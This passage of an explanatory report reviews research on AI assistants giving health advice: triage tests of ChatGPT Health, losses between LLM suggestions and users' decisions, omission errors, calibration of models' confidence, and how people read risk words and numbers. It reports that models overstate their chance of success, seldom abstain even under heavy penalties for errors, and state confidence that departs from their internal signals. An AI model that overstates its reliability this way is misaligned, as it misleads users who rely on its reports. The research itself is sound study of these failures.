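| LLM given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some information was lost between the participant and the LLM. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the LLM had asked. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the LLM could usefully say.

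More information was lost between the LLMs' replies and the participants' final answers. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but only about a third of final answers included one. On average, an LLM suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Knowing that an assistant's list contains the right answer is little help to a person who cannot tell which item it is.

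Two participants with the headache scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages. However, only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o was therefore also missing a fact in the first case, and it could have asked how the headache began. Even without that fact, the symptoms were serious enough that suggesting a dark room was dangerous.

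Some participants handled the LLM's mistakes well. One steered Llama 3 back to the right diagnosis after it had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone. Another withheld information to test the conditions it suggested. Both found ways to check an answer without medical training, although few users are likely to think of them.

The participants were healthy volunteers imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The three LLMs are also old, and none of them reasons at length before replying, as many current assistants can. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

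Kopka and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.2, which they ran in January 2026, and found no overall improvement with newer releases. The most accurate model, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on got 217 of 450 answers wrong, and all but one of those errors recommended more urgent care than the case needed. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the test can't show how well newer models recognize them. The test also had no human users, so it doesn't show whether the losses in conversation have shrunk.

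### The ChatGPT Health test and the reply to it

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency, or triages. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each version, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, which produced 960 messages.

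On the half of the messages that had a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health did best with cases of intermediate urgency and worst with the most and least urgent. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of the emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 64.8% of the cases that people could safely monitor at home.

Both figures rest on very few scenarios. The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers about two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of four classic emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. The asthma failures are still troubling. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an account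 from the researchers' own institution, notes that in one of them ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting.

The 64.8% figure comes from four scenarios and combines two very different rates. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34.4% of the home-care cases when the message included laboratory results or other findings, and 95.3% when it included only symptoms and history. Most people asking from home have only symptoms to report, so the higher rate may be closer to the truth for them.

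According to Pulse, a news site for health professionals, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The test message ended with instructions that few patients would write. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the information given, choose one of four letters even if it would normally have asked a question first, and state its confidence as a percentage.

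Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these instructions mattered. They took the baseline version of each of the 60 vignettes and ran it through six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. On the four emergency vignettes behind the 51.6% figure, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

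| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage of the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

Among the free-text answers to patient-style messages, every one scored as under-triage had been put in the "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" category. These answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test showed high ketones, but scorers had to reduce that plan to a single letter. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question, but the test ended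 before any patient could reply.

Format did not always shift results in the same direction. In an earlier set of tests, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their own asthma scenario. It recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. They first concluded that natural conversation restores correct triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger study.

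Their reply also has limits. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and only one physician checked the rewritten cases. That physician doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department, so some of the measured failure reflects disagreement among doctors.

The 51.6% therefore can't be used as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and an assistant should not quote it to users as a fact about itself. But the reply does not show that users are safe. Advice to go to hospital if ketones are high protects only a patient who has a test kit, uses it and acts on the result. The Oxford participants often failed to take up much simpler correct suggestions. The limit that matters to a person with worsening asthma is that the right advice can change within hours, so they need to know which changes in their condition mean they should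 stop consulting the assistant and get help.

### Severe errors are mostly omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how much harm could result if someone followed an AI system's recommendations exactly. They based 100 cases on questions that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much the benefit outweighed the harm. A system made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it left out an action the patient needed. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

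Across the main set of AI systems, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any LLM in the study. A warning that frightens a user out of acting on an answer could therefore do more harm than the answer, if the user has no other source of help.

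These rates don't apply directly to lay users. Doctors asked the questions in clinical language, with details a patient would seldom have, and the answers were scored against the standard of a full specialist consultation. The automated scorer also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. These are probably less dramatic than a missed diagnosis, but a lack of follow-up can still seriously harm a patient.

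The direction of the finding probably does carry over, because a lay user is less able than a doctor to fill in what an answer leaves out. The size of the problem also varies with the model and the question. *IatroBench* (2026), another test of omissions in medical answers, scored the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. On one question about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 while four of the other five models scored 1.0, yet on several other questions GPT-5.2 scored zero. A user could not have learned which of these answers to distrust from a general statement about how often assistants leave things out.

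Wu and colleagues also had 101 American physicians write treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, largely because they left out some of GPT-5.4's good recommendations. Including all of these would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. So the loss Bean and colleagues found between an LLM's suggestions and the user's decision also occurred with a much newer model and expert users. The physicians may have had good reasons for rejecting some suggestions, but lay users usually have less basis for choosing.

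### Why a benchmark score tells users little

Companies and journalists often cite LLMs' scores on medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with agreed answers. A user might reasonably take a high score as a reason to rely on an assistant. Bean and colleagues checked whether such scores predicted how well their participants did. They chose 236 questions about the same medical conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases, an LLM scored over 80% on the exam questions while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%.

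An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and usually a short list of answers, so it measures what an LLM can do after somebody else has decided what to mention. To include the conversation in the test, Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, as some developers do. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their results for each scenario only weakly predicted how well real people chose an action, and did not predict how well they named conditions.

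Published error rates also measure different things. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". That rate, the 2.9% to 24.6% from Wu and colleagues, and the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health each have a different denominator, and none is the chance that a particular person's next answer will mislead them. A more useful figure would be the share of people with a similar question who made the right decision after consulting the assistant. Measuring that requires a trial with real users for each kind of question.

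The Oxford trial covered only health. People probably also leave out information the assistant needs when they ask legal questions, as the experiment with Chinese civil cases suggests. We can only guess whether people who ask about money overlook correct suggestions as often as the Oxford participants did.

### What people learn from the errors they see

Users who can't rely on test scores will also find it difficult to learn an assistant's limits from experience, because LLMs can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. Researchers call this a jagged frontier. A person who fails at simple arithmetic is unlikely to manage calculus, but users can't assume the same of an LLM.

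Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied how people respond to such errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Because participants could lose real money, their bids measured reliance as well as opinion.

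People bid less the more failures they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. But bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI's performance somewhat more, so people may have been more surprised by them without changing what they would pay.

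Participants were bidding on diagrams with only a few cents at stake, so the result may not apply to decisions about medicines. They also saw a summary of the tool's successes and failures, which an ordinary user never gets. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that one glaring mistake will teach people to be careful. Users seem to keep a rough count of errors, though lay users can count only the ones they notice. The count can help them judge how far to trust an assistant in general, but not which of its answers to doubt. For example, someone who has had fifty good recipes from an assistant has learned almost nothing about the quality of its advice on blood thinners.

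### Choosing the two or three limits worth stating

If an assistant listed all seven kinds of limit before each answer, the one that mattered would be hard to notice. The findings above suggest three questions for choosing which to mention, but this selection procedure is only a proposal.

1. Can the assistant remove the limit? If asking a question or looking up a current rule would close the gap, doing so helps the user more than a warning about it.
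2. Would the limit, if it remains, change what this user does next? A user might supply a fact, check a figure, see someone sooner or decide not to rely on the answer.
3. Is the user likely to be unaware of it? Most people have already heard that AI makes mistakes.

If more than three limits are left, the assistant should state the ones with the greatest expected harm, which is the chance of the error multiplied by how bad the result would be. The assistant can often estimate the chance only roughly, so it has to give more weight to severity.

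Consider again the man with atrial fibrillation, and suppose he mentions his brother's bleed on the same drug.

| Kind of limit | How it could affect him | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | It gives a wrong dose | Point him to the dose on the pharmacy label |
| Omission | It leaves out the signs of serious bleeding | Check that the answer includes them |
| Missing facts | It does not know his kidney results, his other medicines or his doctor's reasons | Ask, then state what is still missing |
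| Outdated knowledge | Guidance has changed since its training | Look up the current guidance |
| Agreement with the user | His brother's bleed tilts the answer against the drug | Ask about bleeding disorders in the family, and otherwise give the story little weight |
| Different answers | Another attempt would weigh the two dangers differently | Base the advice on published guidance |
| Failure between user and assistant | He reads about bleeding and stops his tablets | Begin by telling him not to stop before he has spoken to his doctor or pharmacist |

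The assistant can reduce most of these limits by giving a better answer, so the user does not need to hear about them separately. The missing facts are different, because he may not be able to supply them. He might list his medicines when asked but not know his kidney results or why his doctor chose this drug.

That leaves two limits worth stating. The assistant has not seen his kidney results, which his doctor or pharmacist can check against the dose. It also does not know how his doctor weighed his risk of a stroke against his risk of bleeding, so nothing in its answer is a reason to think the doctor was wrong. The assistant should state both limits near the top of its reply, straight after advising him to keep taking the tablets until he has spoken to his doctor or pharmacist, because he may stop reading once he thinks he has his answer.

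## What an assistant can know about its own reliability

To warn a user that an answer may be wrong, an assistant needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers can get such estimates from an LLM in several ways. The estimates are better than guesswork, but they are often too high, and they can give no sign of an error when the user has left out an important fact.

### Calibration and discrimination

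An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that turn out to be right. Suppose it gives 200 answers and says it is 90% sure of each. It is well calibrated if 180 are right, but overconfident by 15 percentage points if only 150 (75%) are right.

Good calibration doesn't tell a user which answers to check. An assistant that says "80% sure" every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for the right answers and the wrong ones. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The two assistants in this made-up example are both calibrated, and both get 800 of 1,000 questions right:

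| | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, "80% sure" | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Assistant B, "95% sure" | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Assistant B, "45% sure" | 300 | 135 | 165 |

Someone using assistant B can check the 300 doubtful answers and catch 165 of the 200 errors. Someone using assistant A would have to check every answer.

Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed published results in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) and found that most scores on factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4's best score on medical questions was 0.79.

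With scores like those, a model that withholds doubtful answers also withholds many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had a discrimination score of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with a score of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28% of them. A user who can't afford a doctor would lose a lot of good advice. Yona and colleagues therefore want models to give uncertain answers and mark them as uncertain, which helps only if users read the marking correctly.

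### Three ways to estimate confidence

**Token probabilities.** An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. If A gets 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each, the confidence in A is 70%.

Using token probabilities to estimate confidence takes almost no extra computation, because the LLM calculates them anyway, but companies often hide them from outsiders. The method also suits exam questions better than ordinary advice. "Take it with food" and "take it with a meal" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so a low figure may reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the medicine. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that token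 probabilities can be miscalibrated and do not capture every kind of uncertainty.

**Agreement among repeated answers.** A developer can ask an LLM the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. In one version, a second LLM compares each sentence of the original answer with, say, ten new answers. If two of the ten contradict a sentence, the confidence in that sentence is 80%.

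Checking an answer against ten extra ones works for ordinary prose, but it takes time and money. It also misses errors the LLM makes consistently. For example, an assistant that learned an old pension age in training may give the same wrong age all ten times.

An assistant can catch some of its errors by comparing as few as two of its answers to the same question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article, Gemini 3 Pro answered 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld its answer when the two disagreed. The published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. Its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%.

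The easiest way for an outsider to gauge how reliable an LLM's answer is is to ask the LLM how sure it is. This takes a few extra words and works with any model. But the LLM generates its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, so that confidence may depend more on the wording of the request than on the chance of error. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and that their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

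*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an early paper from Anthropic, reported encouraging results. The researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and estimates improved when a model could first compare several of its own answers. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated. This matters for a general-purpose assistant because its users can ask about anything.

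### How well recent models estimate their own errors

The best recent models can report their confidence about as well as a person can, at least on some questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It scored each response by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875.

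Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models at the time. The human score comes from one person who had a minute per question. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic and physical puzzles, not advice.

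*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 answered 82–84% of medical exam questions correctly and was slightly underconfident. The four other models tested, all older or smaller, were less well calibrated.

Models do worse at predicting failure before they start a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would fail. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in turn, gaining a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. Some became more selective after failing, but all remained overconfident.

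AI models were still overconfident as of October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' predicted and actual success on computing tasks. The least overconfident model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

An assistant's opinion of its skill in a whole field may be even less useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a type of task did not reliably predict how well they did. The models' estimates for individual cases were also poorly calibrated, but in many tasks they still helped to show which cases to skip. If the same holds for advice, "I am less sure about this dose" deserves more weight than "I am good at questions about medicines".

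Most assistants express doubt in words such as "probably", which may not match their confidence as measured in other ways. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether each model at least used its hedges consistently. They measured a model's internal confidence by the agreement among its repeated answers, then calculated the average confidence that went with each hedge. Using GPT-5's averages to predict its confidence in new sentences gave errors of 11 percentage points on the same kind of task and 26 points on a different kind. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points.

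Models also tended to use different hedges at similar levels of confidence. The order of a model's hedges by confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but for most models much of that consistency disappeared when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences with no hedge. A user can therefore probably learn more from whether an assistant hedges than from which hedge it uses.

Models may contain better information about their own accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, while their stated confidence followed an almost unrelated pattern. Adjusting the output to match the internal signal improved calibration. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so the model's maker has to do it.

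### Why training can discourage admitting ignorance

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual ways of building and testing LLMs lead them to guess. In the first stage of training, an LLM learns the patterns in a huge body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for instance, so a model that has not seen the date often enough can only produce a plausible one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if all the text is accurate. The opening hours of a small local court might pose the same problem.

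Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant. They could teach it to say "I don't know" at this stage, but they also want high benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

Under plain right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so any guess that could be right has a better expected score than abstaining.

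Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. Abstaining still scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the 60% guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining is now better.

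| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2026 article gives an example of how right-or-wrong grading hides the difference between answering wrongly and declining to answer. On the same 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, so o4-mini looks better on accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Declining therefore gave users about 6 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

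### Objections and later tests

Better grading can't make a model withhold errors that it can't tell apart from right answers. Yona and colleagues think this is the main obstacle, and they doubt that training will fully remove it. If they are right, a stricter threshold would reduce errors mainly by making assistants less useful. GPT-5-mini's results are more encouraging, but they come from obscure trivia questions, where a model may recognize its ignorance more easily than on a medical question that resembles thousands of others.

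Models also may not respond properly to a penalty for errors. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for each error. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty, even when told to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then discarded any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models, but none rose above zero, the score for never answering.

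The 2026 article reported somewhat better results for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough, and each scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9.

In the experiment with paid tasks, by contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions roughly matched their own estimates but were not the best choices, because the estimates were too high. The stakes may explain the difference. An error in that experiment cost only as much as a success earned, whereas Wang and colleagues found that decisions failed to match stated confidence mainly at penalties of 10 or more. A wrong answer about a blood thinner is much more like an error with a severe penalty. The models in these tests are now several releases old, and newer ones may behave differently.

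Training can change when a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to answer or abstain according to a confidence threshold given in the request. An earlier attempt had failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

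Real users rarely state a threshold, as the 2026 article concedes. Someone asking about chest pain is unlikely to add "answer only if you are 90% sure", so the assistant has to infer from the question how much an error would matter. Most advice also requires more options than answering or abstaining. An assistant that is unsure of the right dose can still tell the man with atrial fibrillation not to stop his tablets before speaking to his doctor or pharmacist.

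### Three uncertainties that users may confuse

Suppose this man asks how likely he is to have a stroke without the drug, and the assistant replies that the risk is about 5 in 100 (an illustrative figure) over the next year. He might be unsure about that answer for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of uncertainty | What the assistant could say | What he can do about it |
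|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | "Of 100 people like you, about 5 would have a stroke, and nobody can tell which 5." | Decide whether the risk is worth reducing |
| Gaps in the science | "Few studies included people with your mix of conditions, so the true number could be 3 or 8." | Ask his doctor how to decide when the evidence is thin |
| The assistant's own possible error | "I may have the wrong figure for your age." | Check the figure with his doctor or pharmacist |

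An assistant can be almost certain that a patient's risk of stroke is 5 in 100, or very unsure of that figure. If it tells him only that it is "not certain" he will have a stroke, he can't tell whether it means that chance is involved, that the science is unsettled, or that it may have recalled the figure wrongly. If he mistakes the assistant's poor recall for a gap in the science, he may give up on a question that his pharmacist could quickly answer. He may also keep searching for a precise figure that nobody has, if he thinks the assistant has merely forgotten it. A saver could be confused in the same way, since share prices are unpredictable, economists disagree about future returns, and the assistant may have the tax rules wrong.

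Methods for estimating confidence do not distinguish well between questions on which experts disagree and facts the LLM never learned, because repeated answers may differ in both cases. Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is not enough, and that a model would have to identify why it is uncertain before it could choose suitable words. They list this as an unsolved problem.

### Why a missing fact can leave confidence high

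Each method estimates confidence in an answer to the message the user sent. If the man doesn't mention that his kidneys are weak, the assistant may give the usual dose with high confidence. Repeating the question won't expose the problem, because all ten answers will rest on the same incomplete message.

Calibration doesn't protect him either, because it is an average over many answers. Suppose 100 people send the same message and the usual dose is right for 95 of them. An assistant that tells each of them it is 95% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its answer is wrong for the five with weak kidneys, and they can't tell from its confidence that they are the exceptions. Kalai and colleagues leave such errors out of their theory because nobody can identify them from the question and answer alone. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

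Experiments have only partly tested this. Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with a statement that there was not enough information. Models differed widely in how often they chose it, and some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. When the researchers added notes to the original questions, such as a warning that some clinical details might be incomplete, accuracy hardly changed. But the notes removed no information, so the models had little reason to become less confident.

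Some models lower their confidence when a question is plainly unanswerable. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked questions such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day, models tended to state 25% confidence, the figure for a pure guess. But a question about a common drug looks answerable even when the answer depends on a blood test the user hasn't mentioned, so a model may not lower its confidence.

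So the assistant should ask about missing facts even when its confidence is high. If the man doesn't know his kidney results, "this is the usual dose for someone whose kidneys work normally" is more useful than "95% sure", because he can ask his pharmacist whether it applies to him.

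## Expressing risk and uncertainty in words and numbers

An assistant has to express an estimate so that the user understands it as intended. Researchers studied this problem for decades before chatbots existed, mostly with leaflets and news articles. Their results favour numbers over words such as "likely" and "rare", although people misread numbers too.

### What people take "common" and "rare" to mean

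In 1998 the European Commission gave fixed meanings to five phrases that describe how often a medicine causes a side effect. Readers do not understand the phrases that way. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read about side effects in either words or numbers and then estimated the chance of each. People who read words gave much higher estimates than people who read numbers.

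Current European leaflets pair a word with a number, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence ...*, showed such labels to 1,003 adults in England and asked how likely they would be to get the side effect.

| Label | Official meaning | How far the word raised estimates, compared with a number | Adults who thought the side effect likely or very likely to happen to them, given word and number |
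|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 32 percentage points | 51.9% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35 points | 45.0% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11 points | 8.1% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 points | 5.8% |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | No pooled figure | 4.1% |

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) reports that, among 120 patients taking statins, those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read a number. Errors of this size could put people off a medicine they need. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues combined, people who saw numbers were more willing to take the drug, though almost all of them were only imagining that they needed it.

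Only between 9% and 50% of the people who received a number reported it correctly, and most errors were overestimates. Webster's survey also shows that a word still influences readers when a number follows it in brackets. A weakness of the survey is that its answer scale used the word "likely", which some people may have ticked with 1 in 10 in mind.

Redefining the words probably would not help. When researchers asked people to pick the European label for a frequency of 1 in 200, only 29% chose the official one, "uncommon", and 45% chose "common" (*Risk communication in clinical trials*). People who read "common" imagine something far more frequent than 1 in 10, yet many also use it for something that happens to 1 person in 200, so no single definition fits both how people read the word and how they use it.

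People differ considerably in what they take probability words such as "likely" and "unlikely" to mean, according to a large body of research cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020).

### When a language model chooses the word

LLMs may not use probability words as people do, even though they learned them from human writing. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered from earlier studies the average probabilities that people attached to 115 such expressions. They then had LLMs answer test questions using these kinds of expressions, and calculated which probability for each expression would best predict whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the calculated probabilities differed widely from the human averages.

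| Expression | What people mean by it | Value that best fitted GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Sure | 83% | 84% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" in its ordinary sense would therefore have trusted those answers far too much. GPT-4o's phrases were also ranked wrongly, since "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "almost certain". Duan and colleagues used the human values to separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on a set of school maths problems and got a discrimination score of 0.41, which is worse than tossing a coin. Values fitted to GPT-4o raised the score to about 0.6.

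The individual figures are not very reliable. The 0% accuracy for "likely" probably reflects a shortage of examples. GPT-4o is also an old model, it worked from a list of expressions the researchers supplied, and the study included no lay readers. But Liu and Cohan found a similar problem in newer models, where the choice of hedge added little information beyond the fact that the model had hedged.

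When a model tells a lay user that something is "very likely," the phrase may not match the model's accuracy, and the user may also read it differently from the average person, which compounds the problem. Adding more probability words doesn't make the message more precise. Duan and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten showing that listeners tend to average several probability words into a single middling one.

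### Counts of people

A natural frequency states a risk as a count of people, such as 3 in 100. It helps most when someone has to combine several probabilities, as in a breast screening problem that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made well known. In one version, 1% of the women who attend screening have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has a 90% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9% chance. A woman who has just tested positive wants to know how likely she is to have cancer.

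Many people say about 90%. The correct calculation with percentages uses Bayes' rule:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%.

With counts, the same problem needs hardly any mathematics:

1. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive.
2. The other 990 do not have it, but about 89 of them test positive too.
3. So about 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer, or roughly 1 in 11.

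The 90% is how often the test finds a cancer that is there, not the chance that someone with a positive result has cancer. Counting people makes the two harder to confuse because it keeps the 89 false alarms in view. Someone who pastes a worrying test result into a chat window needs that count, and an assistant can work it out if it knows how common the disease is among people like the user.

For a single risk, the choice between "10 in 100" and "10%" matters less. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write decision aids, accepts either form as long as the statement specifies who is at risk and over what period. It accepts "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" but not "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because a reader can't tell whose chance the second statement describes.

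The form "1 in X" is worse than either. Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review of studies on presenting health numbers, that it changes how people perceive a risk. It also makes risks harder to compare. Few people can see at a glance how much lower 1 in 125 is than 1 in 40, but comparing 8 in 1,000 with 25 in 1,000 is easy.

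### Relative risks, framing and pictures

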